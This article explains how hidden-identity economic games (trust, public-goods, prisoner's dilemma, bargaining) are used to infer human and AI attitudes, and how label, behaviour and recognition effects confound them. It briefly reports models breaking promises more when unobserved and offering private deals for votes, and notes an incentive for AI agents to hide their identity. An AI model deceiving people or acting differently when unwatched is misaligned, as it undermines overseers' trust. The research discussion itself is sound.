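# Testing AI agents in societies of humans and AIs with hidden identities

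## Hidden identities and what a social choice can show

Hidden-identity experiments put people and AI agents, or several AI models, into one game or group without revealing who or what each participant is. Researchers record whom each participant helps, trusts, pays or shuts out, and try to infer attitudes from these choices, such as whether AI agents favour one another or whether people are biased against machines. An AI agent here is a program that takes its own turns, now usually using a large language model (LLM), a system that learns from vast amounts of text to produce more text. Most of the games come from experimental economics, where researchers used them to study people long before machines could hold a conversation. A mixed society is a group in which people and AI agents interact under shared rules, for any number of rounds.

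Suppose four people and three AI agents play a text-only game under assumed names such as Ash and Birch. The players know that the group is mixed but not who is which. In each round, a player receives 10 points, draws another player at random and may send that player any part of the 10. The organiser triples the amount sent, and the recipient may send some of it back. After many rounds, the organiser finds that the AI agents sent an average of 6 points to other AI agents and 4 to people.

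The agents may have sent more to AI players because they favor other AIs. But the same gap would appear if the agents had identified the AI players and expected them to pay back better, or if they couldn't tell who was who and sent more to players who write tidy messages.

### Who is hidden from whom

A player's true identity is what the player is: a human, an AI agent, or an agent that runs on a particular model. The label is what the other players are told about it, which may be true, false or missing. An identity belief is what one player thinks another is, with or without a label. These three can easily differ. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), groups of three people played with one computer-controlled player, which the researchers labelled human in some groups and AI in others. Only the label differed, so a difference in treatment between the two kinds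 of group would be a label effect. If the label stays fixed and treatment changes because of how a player acts or writes, as it would with Rowan's tidy messages, that is a behaviour effect.

Most studies hide AI agents from people. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), researchers gave human and artificial teammates neutral names and did not mention that any teammate could be an AI. Afterwards, each participant marked each teammate as Human, AI or Not sure. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) describes teams of three with one or two undisclosed AI members. In the seven-player game, by contrast, the players know that there is something to guess.

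Hiding from AI agents which players are human is rarer, and researchers often simulate it. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had AI agents play in groups of five. In one condition, they told each agent that some players were AI and some human, and "You don't know which is which", though all five were AI. This can test how agents respond to uncertainty about humans, but it involves no human behaviour. In the full design, which the seven-player game uses, humans and AI agents actually play together and neither know which players are human.

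An AI model's identity can also be hidden from other models. In most of their runs, Seyedin and colleagues identified players to one another only by number; in others they added the model's name, so that Agent 1 became "Agent 1 (Claude)". Whether players see these names matters for any claim of in-group bias, which means treating members of one's own category better than others without a reason in the task. An AI agent might favor AI systems in general or its own model family, and an experiment that hides only whether a player is human or AI tests only for bias toward AI systems in general.

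One reason to hide identities is that the label alone can change how people treat a player. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a study in which Dvorak and colleagues ran classic economic games with 3,552 participants, who showed less trust, cooperation and fairness when they knew that their opponent was an LLM. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players presented as AI earned £0.725 a round in mixed groups, while players presented as human earned £0.879. A game with open labels therefore measures prejudice about the word "AI" along with any response to what the agent does. The lower earnings also give an AI agent whose goal is to earn well a reason to hide that it is an AI.

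People asked for their opinion of an AI partner may also, out of politeness, give the answer the researcher seems to want, a problem known as experimenter demand. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, dealt with this by replacing a rating with a decision that had consequences. After one round, participants chose whether to play the next with the same agent or alone.

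A player who suspects that the experiment is about fairness to machines may act fairly for the sake of appearances. Economists have long guarded against this with double-blind procedures, in which neither the other players nor the experimenter can connect a decision with a person. In *How to identify trust and reciprocity* (Cox, 2004), for example, participants drew lettered keys from a box and later collected their money from lettered mailboxes with no experimenter in the room. It is doubtful that this precaution matters much, at least in trust games. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) pooled 162 such games with more than 23,000 participants and found that the double-blind protocol had no significant effect on behaviour, while people sent less when the counterpart was simulated. This suggests that the kind of counterpart affected behaviour more than being observed did.

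### Four games

In the dictator game, one player receives money and decides how much to give to another player, who makes no decisions. The first player cannot gain money by giving, so researchers usually interpret giving as concern for the other player's outcome (or as confusion about the rules).

In the trust game, also called the investment game, the recipient can send money back. In the version that Cox used, sender and recipient each start with $10. The sender passes on any whole number of dollars, the experimenter triples it, and the recipient returns any amount they like. If both care only about their own money, the recipient will keep everything, the sender will foresee this and send nothing, and the pair will finish with $20 when they could have had $40. People do not play this way. *The determinants of trust*, a survey of six countries, notes that the average transfer across the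 162 games was half of the sender's money.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, each player scores 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator scores 0. A player always scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, each scores 1 instead of 3. When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can reward or punish the other's earlier choices.

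A public-goods game spreads the same conflict over a group. In the one that Seyedin and colleagues built on, five players receive 20 tokens each per round and player i puts c_i of them into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so that

payoff of player i = (20 − c_i) + 1.6 × (sum of all contributions) / 5

A player gets back only 0.32 of a token for each token they put in the pot. Keeping everything therefore earns a player the most in a single round, whatever the others do, although each player would end with 32 tokens instead of 20 if everyone contributed everything.

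### One transfer, several explanations

The amount sent in a trust game can reflect generosity as well as trust, since a generous person would send money even without trusting the recipient. Researchers commonly read the amount as trust, and *Measuring Trust* calls it "a natural measure" of trust.

Cox separated trust from generosity by running the trust game alongside a dictator game with the same choices and the same tripling, but in which the recipient could send nothing back. Senders gave $5.97 on average in the trust game and $3.63 in the dictator game, where 19 of the 30 gave something. Only the $2.34 difference can count as trust, so treating the full $5.97 as trust would overstate it by a factor of about two and a half. In a third game, which tested recipients, the experimenter imposed the unequal sums that senders' decisions had produced in the trust game. Recipients returned $2.06,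 compared with $4.94 when a sender had chosen to send the money.

Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2020) replicated the result for senders among online workers in *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, as did Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026) in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*. Neither study replicated the result for recipients. It is therefore reasonably safe to divide a sender's behavior into trust and generosity, but much less safe to interpret a recipient's repayment as gratitude.

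Trust in turn rests on expectation, and expectation needs no goodwill at all. Take a sender who cares only about points, starts with 10, sends s and expects the recipient to return a share r of the tripled amount. The sender expects to finish with

10 − s + 3rs = 10 + (3r − 1)s

If r is above one third, every point sent makes a profit and the best plan is to send all 10. If r is below one third, the best plan is to send none. (The threshold is one half if the experimenter doubles the transfer instead of tripling it.) Suppose one of the AI agents in the seven-player game expects AI players to return 40 per cent and people to return 30 per cent. Sending 10 points to an AI player should bring back 12, and sending 10 to a person should bring back 9. The agent will therefore send everything to players it believes are AI and nothing to players it believes are human, which looks like group loyalty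 even though the agent has no feelings about either group.

A selfish player who thinks one group slightly more reliable than another can send everything to the first and nothing to the second, because real return rates lie close to the break-even point of one third. Recipients in *The determinants of trust* sent back 34 per cent on average. In the study by Cox, the average return was about 28 per cent of the average tripled transfer, so senders lost a little. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) reports similar losses in many trust experiments.

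An obvious remedy is to ask players what they expect. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) did this with language models in *Social Priors*, but the answers did not settle the matter. They fine-tuned copies of one model, Qwen3-32B, which means they trained the finished model further on chosen texts. Some copies were trained on documents in which people use AI chatbots mostly to help others, and some on documents about the same tasks in which people use them mostly to exploit others. The copies then played a trust game in which the experimenter triples the amount sent. In a separate query, they forecast how much they would get back if they sent the full $10.

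When the other player was an AI-assistant user with a record of ten generous exchanges, both kinds of copy forecast about $15. On that forecast a selfish sender should send everything. The copies that had read about helpful users sent about $8.6 and the copies that had read about exploiters sent $3.7. Expectation, at least as the models stated it, cannot explain that difference. (A model may of course produce a forecast in one query and make no use of it in another.)

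The comparison also shows how a habit from training can look like an attitude. The two kinds of copy played the same game and had no history with the player in question, but they had read different things in training. The habit could be specific. After ten exchanges in which the other side had returned very little, the copies that had read about exploiters sent 8 cents to a person and $7.19 to a random device with the same record. Sending $7 to such a device is a bad bet, so careful calculation doesn't explain the choice either. A second model, OLMo-3.1-32B, showed a weaker preference for the device, sending it $3.50 and the person $1.50.

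Models also have habits that no experimenter gave them. Seyedin and colleagues had six models play the public-goods game in groups of identical copies, without messages or a manager. Claude Sonnet 4.5 contributed in every round, 10 of its 20 tokens on average, while Grok 3 contributed in 16 per cent of cases and Qwen Plus never did. Contributing half every time looks more like a default than a judgement about the other players. In a mixed society, an observer could easily mistake such defaults for friendliness or hostility towards the other players.

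The agent may also just be following instructions. The standard prompt in that experiment ends with the goal "Maximize your own total earnings". Qwen's zero follows that instruction, at least in a game with no later rounds, so it would be odd to count it as selfishness. Prompts can also assign a character. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes work by Willis and colleagues in which agents received aggressive, cooperative or neutral dispositions for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their choices reflected both the assigned disposition and the underlying model, with GPT-4o favouring aggressive agents more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

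### What leaks through a hidden identity

All of these problems would exist even if every label were visible. Hiding the labels adds another, which can be stated exactly in a few lines of algebra.

Let an AI agent send a points to players it believes to be AI and h points to players it believes to be human, and call the difference d = a − h. This is the quantity that a study of bias wants to know. Let q be the recognition rate, the share of cases in which the agent's belief matches the other player's true identity, and suppose for now that it is the same for AI players and for people. The agent takes a true AI player for an AI with probability q and for a human with probability 1 − q, so that player receives qa + (1 − q)h on average. A true human receives (1 − q)a + qh. The records show only true identities, and the difference between them is

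[qa + (1 − q)h] − [(1 − q)a + qh] = (2q − 1)(a − h) = (2q − 1)d

The most extreme agent possible sends all 10 points to anyone it believes to be AI and nothing to anyone it believes to be human, so d = 10. If it recognises 90 per cent of players correctly, the observed difference is 8 points. At 60 per cent the difference is 2 points, and at 50 per cent, which is guessing, it is zero.

So when identities are perfectly hidden, an agent that strongly favors AIs or people leaves the same record as an impartial one. If a study conceals identities completely and finds that AI agents treat AI players and people alike, that result is no evidence that the agents are impartial. This is a problem because careful designers tend to aim for complete concealment.

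Imperfect hiding has the opposite defect, because the same gap can come from different mixes of partisanship and skill at identifying AIs. In the seven-player game, an all-or-nothing loyalist with q = 0.6 produces the figures of 6 points and 4 points, but so does a mildly partial agent with q = 0.9 that sends 6.25 points to players it believes to be AI and 3.75 to players it believes to be human. If one model shows a gap of 8 points and another a gap of 2, the two may be equally partisan and the first better at identifying other AIs.

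With a good estimate of q, one can estimate the underlying gap by dividing the observed gap by 2q − 1. At q = 0.6 this multiplies both the gap and its statistical error by five, so weak recognition calls for far larger samples. Recognition rates also often differ between AI players and people. If an agent recognises AI players at rate q_A and people at rate q_H, the divisor becomes q_A + q_H − 1. Participants who assume that everyone in a chat is human might correctly identify 95% of people but only 10% of AI agents. The divisor is then 0.05, so a 10-point gap caused by dislike of machines would appear as half a point.

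Estimating q is hard because asking people whether a partner is an AI can create the belief. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants exchanged messages with a human partner and an LLM partner. They trusted the LLM more and sent it 70 to 80 per cent of their messages. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an LLM, 20 of 22 participants picked the right one. Using that 91 per cent as q would suggest that people knowingly preferred the LLM, but very likely most of them had not considered whether either partner was an LLM while they were typing. The formula needs the value of q at the time of the choice, and a researcher who stops the game to ask for it prompts the players to look for an AI.

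The formula also assumes that the two groups differ only in what others believe about their identity. If others happen to like how AI players write or play, this adds a behaviour effect b, and the recorded gap is (2q − 1)d + b. When identities are perfectly hidden (q = 0.5), any gap equals b, so even a positive result reflects how AI players behave rather than how anyone feels about AI.

### Whether a language model has motives

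A motive is what a participant is trying to bring about, as distinct from what it expects others to do. The word is hard to define even when applied to people, and applying it to a language model is open to the objection that the model isn't trying to do anything.

One response, taken in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026), is to treat a motive as a stable behavioural disposition and set aside the agent's inner life. In this account, anyone who delegates a task to an AI agent accepts a risk based on beliefs about its behaviour, "with or without consciousness", and trustworthiness is the extent to which the agent reciprocates that trust. The paper treats trustworthiness as a tendency the model brings to the game, and estimates it with a chain of repeated trust games whose answers settle into a stable distribution.

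In *Measuring an artificial intelligence agent's trust in humans using machine incentives*, Johnson and Obradovich (2022) also studied what they called trust-like behaviour, not whether the model had any conception of trust. Their model, a long-superseded relative of GPT-3.5, could either have a researcher buy a fixed quantity of its services or let him choose to buy anything from none to three times that quantity. When promised real purchases, it chose the trusting option in 103 of 110 games. When chance determined the amount instead, it never chose the risky option. This control rules out a general preference for risk, but it cannot distinguish a disposition to trust people from a learned association between talk of people and talk of trust.

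The argument against calling these tendencies motives is that they change too easily. Seyedin and colleagues concluded that the honesty of their models "behaves more like a strategic equilibrium than a fixed trait". When players could no longer see who had punished them, the share of stated intentions that Claude broke rose from zero to 2 per cent, and Grok's rose from zero to 4.3 per cent. When the position of manager came with a salary, three models that had never offered private deals for votes began offering them. The change in deal-making is stronger evidence than the figures for broken promises, which are small and come from five runs per condition without error estimates.

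But a stable motive would also lead an agent to behave differently when incentives change. Someone who wants money acts differently when the payoffs change, and these agents were instructed to want money. A disposition in the useful sense has to persist through changes that shouldn't matter, such as a rewording of the rules or a new name for the same opponent, and the authors warn that their findings are specific to particular model versions and prompts. The fine-tuning results of Kumar and colleagues offer evidence both for and against such dispositions. A tendency that a batch of documents can install seems flimsy, although human character has causes too. Once installed, the tendency carried over to kinds of partner that the documents never described, which is roughly what one would expect of a disposition.

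This objection predates language models. A referee of Cox's paper doubted that preferences belong to people at all, because the three games might evoke three different norms of fairness, and the players might be following whichever rule of thumb each game brought to mind. Cox left the question to later authors. The objection is stronger for an AI agent, since the experimenter who wants to discover the agent's motives has usually written some of them into the prompt.

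## Public-goods games with computer partners

A player who gives in a public-goods game may want to help the group, or may wrongly believe that giving earns them more money. Economists tried to separate these explanations by replacing the rest of the group with computers. Computers don't benefit from money, so a player who still gives can't be doing so out of kindness towards the other members.

In the version that Houser and Kurzban (2002) used for *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, each of four players received 50 tokens a round. A token was worth one cent to a player who kept it. In the common pot it was worth half a cent to every member of the group, including members who had put in nothing. If player i contributes c_i tokens, then in cents

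payoff of player i = (50 − c_i) + 0.5 × (sum of all contributions)

If the other three players contribute 93 tokens in total, a player who contributes nothing earns 50 + 46.5 = 96.5 cents. Contributing 25 tokens earns the player 84 cents, and contributing all 50 earns 71.5. Each token contributed costs the player half a cent and earns the other three a combined 1.5 cents. That gain is a reason to contribute if the others are people, but no one receives it if they are computers.

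Houser and Kurzban placed 20 students in five all-human groups and grouped each of another 32 with three computers. The instructions described the computers as "robots" that followed preset instructions. Before every decision, the screen showed how many tokens the computers were about to contribute and a reminder that the student could not change that number. Over ten rounds, students with human partners contributed 52.8 per cent of their tokens, and students with computer partners contributed 28.6 per cent.

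### The subtraction

Giving among humans has two parts. One would occur even if nobody benefited, because the player has misread the rules or is following a habit, and the other occurs because somebody benefits. Giving to computers contains only the part that needs no beneficiary. If that part is equally large in both conditions, subtraction removes it:

52.8 − 28.6 = 24.2 percentage points

Concern for others could therefore explain 24.2 of the 52.8 points, or 46 per cent of the giving in human groups. Houser and Kurzban attributed the remaining 54 per cent to confusion. Some of their students showed this confusion in questionnaires afterwards, for instance by saying that investing in the group had earned them more.

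The 46 per cent is an upper limit on the share of contributions due to concern for others. The human groups stayed together for all ten rounds, so a selfish player could contribute early to encourage the others to contribute later. Players couldn't influence preset computers this way, so the subtraction counts these strategic contributions as concern for others.

Confusion probably also differed between the two conditions. From the first round to the last, contributions fell from 62 to 51 per cent in the human groups and from 46 to 14 per cent with computers. Houser and Kurzban concluded that fading confusion could explain the whole decline among humans. But by the same subtraction, concern for others must have grown from 16 points to 37, which is hard to believe of people who were watching their partners give less. More likely, the students with computer partners worked out the incentives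 sooner because the screen repeatedly showed them that the other contributions were fixed. Houser and Kurzban warned that their design might understate confusion for this reason. Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008) withheld the information that players needed to understand the game, instead of using computer partners. Learning under those conditions explained 41 per cent of the change in contributions over time, which they regarded as a lower bound.

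### Conditional cooperators

Many economists had come to believe that about half of people are conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more, out of a sense of fairness. The evidence came largely from the strategy method, in which participants fill in a table before play, stating how much they will give for each average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. They therefore don't have to guess what the others will do, but the method doesn't test whether they understand the payoffs.

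Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, gave the table to 72 people who knew that their three partners were computers. According to the paper's counts, as quoted on the news site ZME Science, 36 (50 per cent) were conditional cooperators, 15 (21 per cent) never contributed, and 21 (29 per cent) did something else. Earlier experiments with human partners had found similar proportions. When the participants later played with people, their behaviour correlated with how they had played with computers, and those who misunderstood the game tended to cooperate more. Burton-Chellew's explanation, in Oxford University's *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions*, was that many of these players seemed to think generosity would make them money.

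A sample of 72 is small, and the comparison with human partners in the strategy method relied on other researchers' experiments. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) fixed both problems by having 845 participants in Lausanne fill in the table twice, once for human partners and once for computers that contributed at random. They gave an average of 6.8 units out of 20 to groups of people and 6.0 to groups of computers. The 0.8-unit difference means that concern for others could explain only about 11 per cent of the giving. Just 7 per cent of participants cooperated conditionally with people and gave nothing to computers, as a fair-minded person who understood the game would. Another 65 per cent cooperated conditionally with both. Of the 64 participants who received a table already filled with zeros, 45 changed it to give computers something.

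The table is probably part of the reason one experiment leaves 46 per cent and the other 11. In it, people answer the same question 21 times with a different number each time, which suggests to them that their answers ought to vary. Wording matters too. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, point to an earlier experiment in which people gave less to computers when the instructions called contributions donations instead of investments. The share of human giving that is due to confusion therefore depends on the instructions.

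### Other reasons to give to a computer

All of this treats giving to a computer as a mistake, but it might be a social response. In *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma*, people playing a prisoner's dilemma cooperated with a computer about as often as with a human, but defected more often against a roulette wheel. If people respond socially to computers, the subtraction removes social behaviour as well as errors. However, those players knew nothing about how the computer made its choices and could imagine that it learned from theirs. Houser and Kurzban told their students that the computers followed a preset course, and the Lausanne participants knew that theirs chose at random, so the computers in both experiments were much more like the roulette wheel.

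In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, players put coins into a virtual box without knowing that other players' coins affect what comes out. In a version whose payoffs made learning difficult, they were still putting in about half their coins in the final round. An observer with only the records would think the players were fairly cooperative, even though they didn't know they were in a group.

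Participants may also disbelieve the instructions. Someone who suspects that the "computers" are people in the next room has a reason to be generous, while others may suspect that their supposedly human partners are programs. In *The Social Learning-Generosity (SL-Gen) Task*, 553 people played a trust game after being told that their partners were past participants. When asked what they had believed instead, 88 described a program or computer and 59 an AI or bots. Doubt in either the human or the computer condition shrinks the measured difference between the two, as poor recognition does when identities are hidden. If a quarter of the players in the human condition think they face programs, and everyone in the computer condition believes the instructions, the measured difference is three quarters of the true one.

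The hardest objection to answer is that people may cooperate out of habit. They spend their lives in groups where cooperation usually benefits them or is at least expected, and they may apply the same rule of thumb in the laboratory. The Lausanne paper accepts this possibility but replies that a habit strong enough to be misapplied to computers can be misapplied just as easily to strangers in a one-off game. That seems right as a point about inferring motives, but it would still be odd to call such people confused, since the habit may do a lot of good outside the laboratory.

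Katuščák and Miklánek (2022), in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, avoided computer partners, partly because critics had objected that participants might not know who collects a computer's earnings. Real people received the money in every condition. The conditions differed in the number that participants saw before deciding, which ranged from the average their partners had chosen to give to an average of random numbers unrelated to anybody's contribution. People still gave more when the irrelevant number was higher. This accounted for about two thirds of conditional cooperation, and for 45 per cent in a follow-up limited to participants who had shown a strong understanding of the instructions. Dislike of unequal payoffs explained most of the rest, and returning kindness explained almost nothing. The design measures only how far people match a number, so it has no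 bearing on someone who gives the same generous amount every time. But the findings do show that people's feelings about computers don't fully explain the Lausanne result.

### The defence of social preferences

Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, tested whether people give because they don't know that keeping everything pays best. They told some participants which strategies maximise individual and group income, and told others nothing. If confusion explained giving, the informed participants should have given less, but contributions did not differ significantly. They concluded that confusion about the best strategy is unlikely to explain cooperation. The result is evidence against the confusion account, although participants can read a correct statement and still not act on it.

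Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, trained participants more and then repeated the comparison with computers. This time people gave significantly more to humans than to computers, and the mix of behavioural types also differed. Wang and colleagues attributed what people still gave to computers mainly to social norms.

Researchers dispute how well the training worked. By Wang and colleagues' own test, at most 4 per cent of participants misunderstood the game. That test asked how much a player should contribute to earn the most if the others had put in 30 units. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed out that 74 per cent of participants in the second experiment failed the question from the 2016 study, which asks whether the most profitable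 contribution depends on what others contribute. The correct answer is that it does not. A player who has learned to answer "zero" to the first question may still think that giving more will lead others to give more in the same round. Fosgaard and Wengström added that the experiment had no group with ordinary training, so it could not show that the extra training had reduced confusion. Wang and colleagues answered both letters, and in the title of their reply to Strømland they say that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

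The critics are more convincing about comprehension, since it is hard to call a group well informed when three quarters of its members fail such a basic question. But Wang and colleagues do show that giving can depend on whether people benefit. It also matters little for inferring attitudes from choices whether people give to computers by mistake or because they follow a norm, since they aren't responding to who their partners are in either case.

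### The no-beneficiary condition for AI agents

An AI agent may also contribute out of habit or because it misreads the payoffs. To call the contribution generous, a researcher needs a control condition in which nobody benefits from it. No published study appears to have run this control on language models in a public-goods game.

The prompts that researchers do use often leave unclear who benefits. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt mentions "3 other players" without saying what they are. Each player receives half of everything in the pot. Houser and Kurzban used the same rule for groups of the same size, so a researcher could copy their control by rewriting the description of the other three. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) did vary the description. Most of the models raised or lowered their first-round contributions by two or three points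 when told that they were playing against themselves. The description therefore matters, but a copy of the model is still a player who collects points. The random device in Kumar and colleagues' trust game comes closer to Houser and Kurzban's control.

The phrase "computer player" is unsuitable for an AI agent because the agent may take it to mean another AI, and the experiment is testing how the agent treats other AIs. The researcher has to state in the prompt that a random-number generator sets the other contributions and that nobody receives the other shares. The agent's own payoff must stay the same, or the researcher will have changed its incentives as well as who benefits from its contributions.

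Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a researcher can start the same model afresh for every condition, whereas a participant in Lausanne who filled in the second table remembered the first. But the models have also been trained on the literature about these games. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), one model wrote in its reasoning that the task was a classic scenario "often called a 'Public Goods Game.'" Such a model might contribute half because people in experiments do. It might equally recognise the control condition and contribute nothing because that is the textbook answer, in which case subtracting its control contribution would make it look kinder than it is.

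The control is more useful for testing claims about kindness than claims about favouritism. Suppose an agent gives 12 tokens when its partners are AI agents, 10 when they are human and 9 when a random-number generator stands in for them. Subtracting 9 from the first two figures leaves the gap between AI and human partners at 2 tokens. But it lowers the estimate of the agent's generosity, because at most 3 of the 12 tokens given to AI agents and 1 of the 10 given to humans depend on anybody being there to receive them.

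## True and false partner labels in cooperation and bargaining

In most experiments that compare human partners with bots, the label and the partner's behaviour change together. A researcher can separate their effects by using false labels, telling some participants that their bot partner is human and others that their human partner is a bot.

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, did this with 698 people recruited online. Each played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with one partner. The bot used S++, a learning algorithm rather than a language model. S++ rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection. The table shows how many people were in each condition and roughly how often they cooperated.

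| | Told "human" | Told "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Human partner | 170 people, about 46% | 180 people, about 36% |
| Bot partner | 160 people, about 51% | 188 people, about 41% |

The percentages are a reconstruction, because the paper plots the four conditions as curves and prints no averages for them. It does print overall cooperation of 41 per cent with human partners and 46 per cent with bots, and a drop of about ten points when a bot's nature was revealed. Suppose the bot label costs a human partner ten points too. If people who knew their partner was human cooperated x per cent of the time, then

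[170x + 180(x − 10)] / 350 = 41

which gives x = 46. The same calculation for bot partners gives 51 and 41.

The label effect is the difference between the columns, averaged over the two kinds of partner. The behaviour effect is the difference between the rows, averaged over the two labels:

label effect = ½[(46 − 36) + (51 − 41)] = 10 points

behaviour effect = ½[(51 − 46) + (41 − 36)] = 5 points

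The bots were about five percentage points better than humans at winning cooperation, but labelling them as bots reduced cooperation with them by ten points. A study with only true labels would have just the top-left and bottom-right cells, which show 46 per cent cooperation with humans and 41 per cent with bots. From those two figures, a reader might wrongly conclude that the bots were worse at winning cooperation.

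Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues ran a regression with separate terms for the label and the partner's true nature but no interaction term. It therefore can't show whether the label hurts a bot more than it hurts a human, and the reconstruction has to assume that it doesn't.

### How a label changes later behaviour

The ten points also include more than people's reaction to the label, because the bot adapts to its partner. S++ stores an aspiration level, which is the payoff it expects from its partner. This level starts at 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation. When the partner defects, it falls, and the algorithm becomes less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. It fell further when participants knew that they were playing with a bot. Someone who defected because of the label could therefore face a less cooperative bot later, which gave them a better reason to defect. Human partners presumably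 react to defection in a similar way. The ten points are therefore a fair measure of the effect of disclosure over a whole game, but they probably overstate the initial prejudice.

The opening rounds give a closer measure of that prejudice. In round 1, before anyone had seen a move, the label made no significant difference. In rounds 2 and 3, people cooperated less with a supposed bot, whatever their partner had done so far. Perhaps they gave the bot a chance and then judged its moves more harshly than they would have judged the same moves from a human. But the estimates are too imprecise to establish this. The label's coefficient was 0.13 in round 1 and 0.40 in round 3, with standard errors of about 0.15, so the effect could have been as large in round 1 as in round 3.

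Another 190 people played with a bot they knew was a bot. Beforehand, they read that data suggested they would do better if they treated it like a human. The advice was probably sound, since people who cooperated more with bots also earned more (r = 0.58), but these 190 people behaved essentially like those who had not read it. If the penalty came only from low expectations, the advice should have reduced it, at least among those who believed the advice.

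*When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers only the bottom row of the table. Thirty people each played three 50-round games against GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers introduced once as a human, once as a rule-based AI and once as an LLM. How much participants cooperated depended on the label. The model received each participant's choices and could adjust to them, so here too the label could affect the model's play by changing the participant's choices.

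### Dividing twelve points

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri presented some players to their opponents as AI, although every player was a person. The study analysed 2,234 people from 776 groups of three.

Each group divided 12 points using a grid in which every cell was one possible split. Players proposed a split by selecting its cell and could not communicate in any other way. A split became final once at least two players had stayed on its cell for ten seconds, so two players could agree on a split that gave the third nothing. Each point was worth £0.255 at the start of a round, and its value fell steadily to zero over 120 seconds. Each group played ten rounds, and one round drawn at random determined each player's bonus.

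The players kept the same partners and labels throughout. They saw each opponent marked as Human or AI, but their own position only as "You". If players had known that they appeared as AI, they might have asked for less, or pushed harder to compensate, and the gap would have reflected their own behaviour as well as their opponents'. Godazgar and colleagues adapted the game from a study of gender, in which women earned less than men, mostly because they were left out of agreements. That study could not separate the label from the behaviour in this way, because women know their own gender.

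There were four kinds of group, with H for a player shown as human and A for a player shown as AI. The last column is the average payoff per round across the three positions, calculated from the other columns.

| Group | Number of groups | Shown as human | Shown as AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 93 | £0.805 | none | £0.805 |
| AHH | 289 | £0.882 | £0.659 | £0.808 |
| AAH | 306 | £0.873 | £0.756 | £0.795 |
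| AAA | 88 | none | £0.768 | £0.768 |

Across all mixed groups, the gap was £0.154 a round (£0.879 against £0.725), but players' average earnings were nearly the same in every kind of group. The label mostly moved money from one player to another, whereas distrust in a prisoner's dilemma can leave both players poorer.

A player could lose money by being left out or by getting a poor share. Players shown as AI were part of 83.5 per cent of final agreements, compared with 88.2 per cent for players shown as human. When they were included, they earned £0.873 and £0.996 respectively. Let P be the share of rounds in which a player was included and E the average payoff in those rounds, with H and A for the two labels. The gap then splits into two parts:

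gap = (P_H − P_A) × (E_H + E_A)/2 + (E_H − E_A) × (P_H + P_A)/2

= 0.047 × £0.935 + £0.123 × 0.859

= £0.044 + £0.106 = £0.150

Exclusion accounts for 29 per cent of the gap and worse terms for 71 per cent. (The total is £0.150 here instead of £0.154 because it weights every round equally, not every participant.)

These percentages describe where the money went rather than measure two independent causes. Some players shown as AI may have entered an agreement only by accepting bad terms, which would reduce the exclusion part and increase the other. Exclusion can't explain the whole gap, because players shown as human earned an estimated £0.117 more even when all three players joined the agreement. Slower agreements didn't cause the gap either, since a point was worth almost the same to both kinds of player when they settled (£0.209 and £0.207).

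The difference began with the opening offers. Players labeled human who faced one opponent with each label offered 3.33 points to the one labeled human and 2.39 to the one labeled AI. Players labeled AI made similar offers, 3.23 and 2.58. These players were people who didn't know they had an AI label, so anyone who took the labels as true might wrongly conclude that AIs favor humans over other AIs.

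### Low expectations or low standing

Godazgar and colleagues leave open whether the lower offers reflect what players expected an AI to do, how much moral standing they gave it, or both. A selfish player offers as little as the other side will accept, and might expect an AI to accept less than a person would. Another player might expect a person and an AI to accept the same amount, but think it fair to offer the AI less.

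Among players who faced one opponent of each kind, those shown as human made 62.9 per cent of their two-player agreements with the human. For those shown as AI, the figure was 52.8 per cent, close to an even split. Players also did not keep reliably more when they made a deal with a supposed AI (5.37 points compared with 5.26). These results are weak evidence against the idea that players were looking for a partner who would accept a smaller share, since players who simply expected AI opponents to do so should have wanted them as partners. The evidence is weak because an agreement needs both sides and doesn't show whom either would have preferred.

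The researchers told half of the groups that they might include autonomous AI agents, and the other half that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI agent. A delegate's earnings go to a person, so if players gave AI less because nobody would benefit from the money, the gap should have been smaller with the "delegate" description. It was £0.148, compared with £0.160 with the "agent" description, and the difference was not significant.

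A non-significant difference does not show that two effects are equal, so researchers use an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter. Here the threshold was 0.2 standard deviations, or £0.071. The 90 per cent confidence interval for the change ran from −£0.072 to £0.057, just outside the permitted range, so the result is inconclusive (p = 0.051). Even a pass would have left open the possibility that the delegate description nearly halved the £0.150 penalty, because the threshold is almost half that amount.

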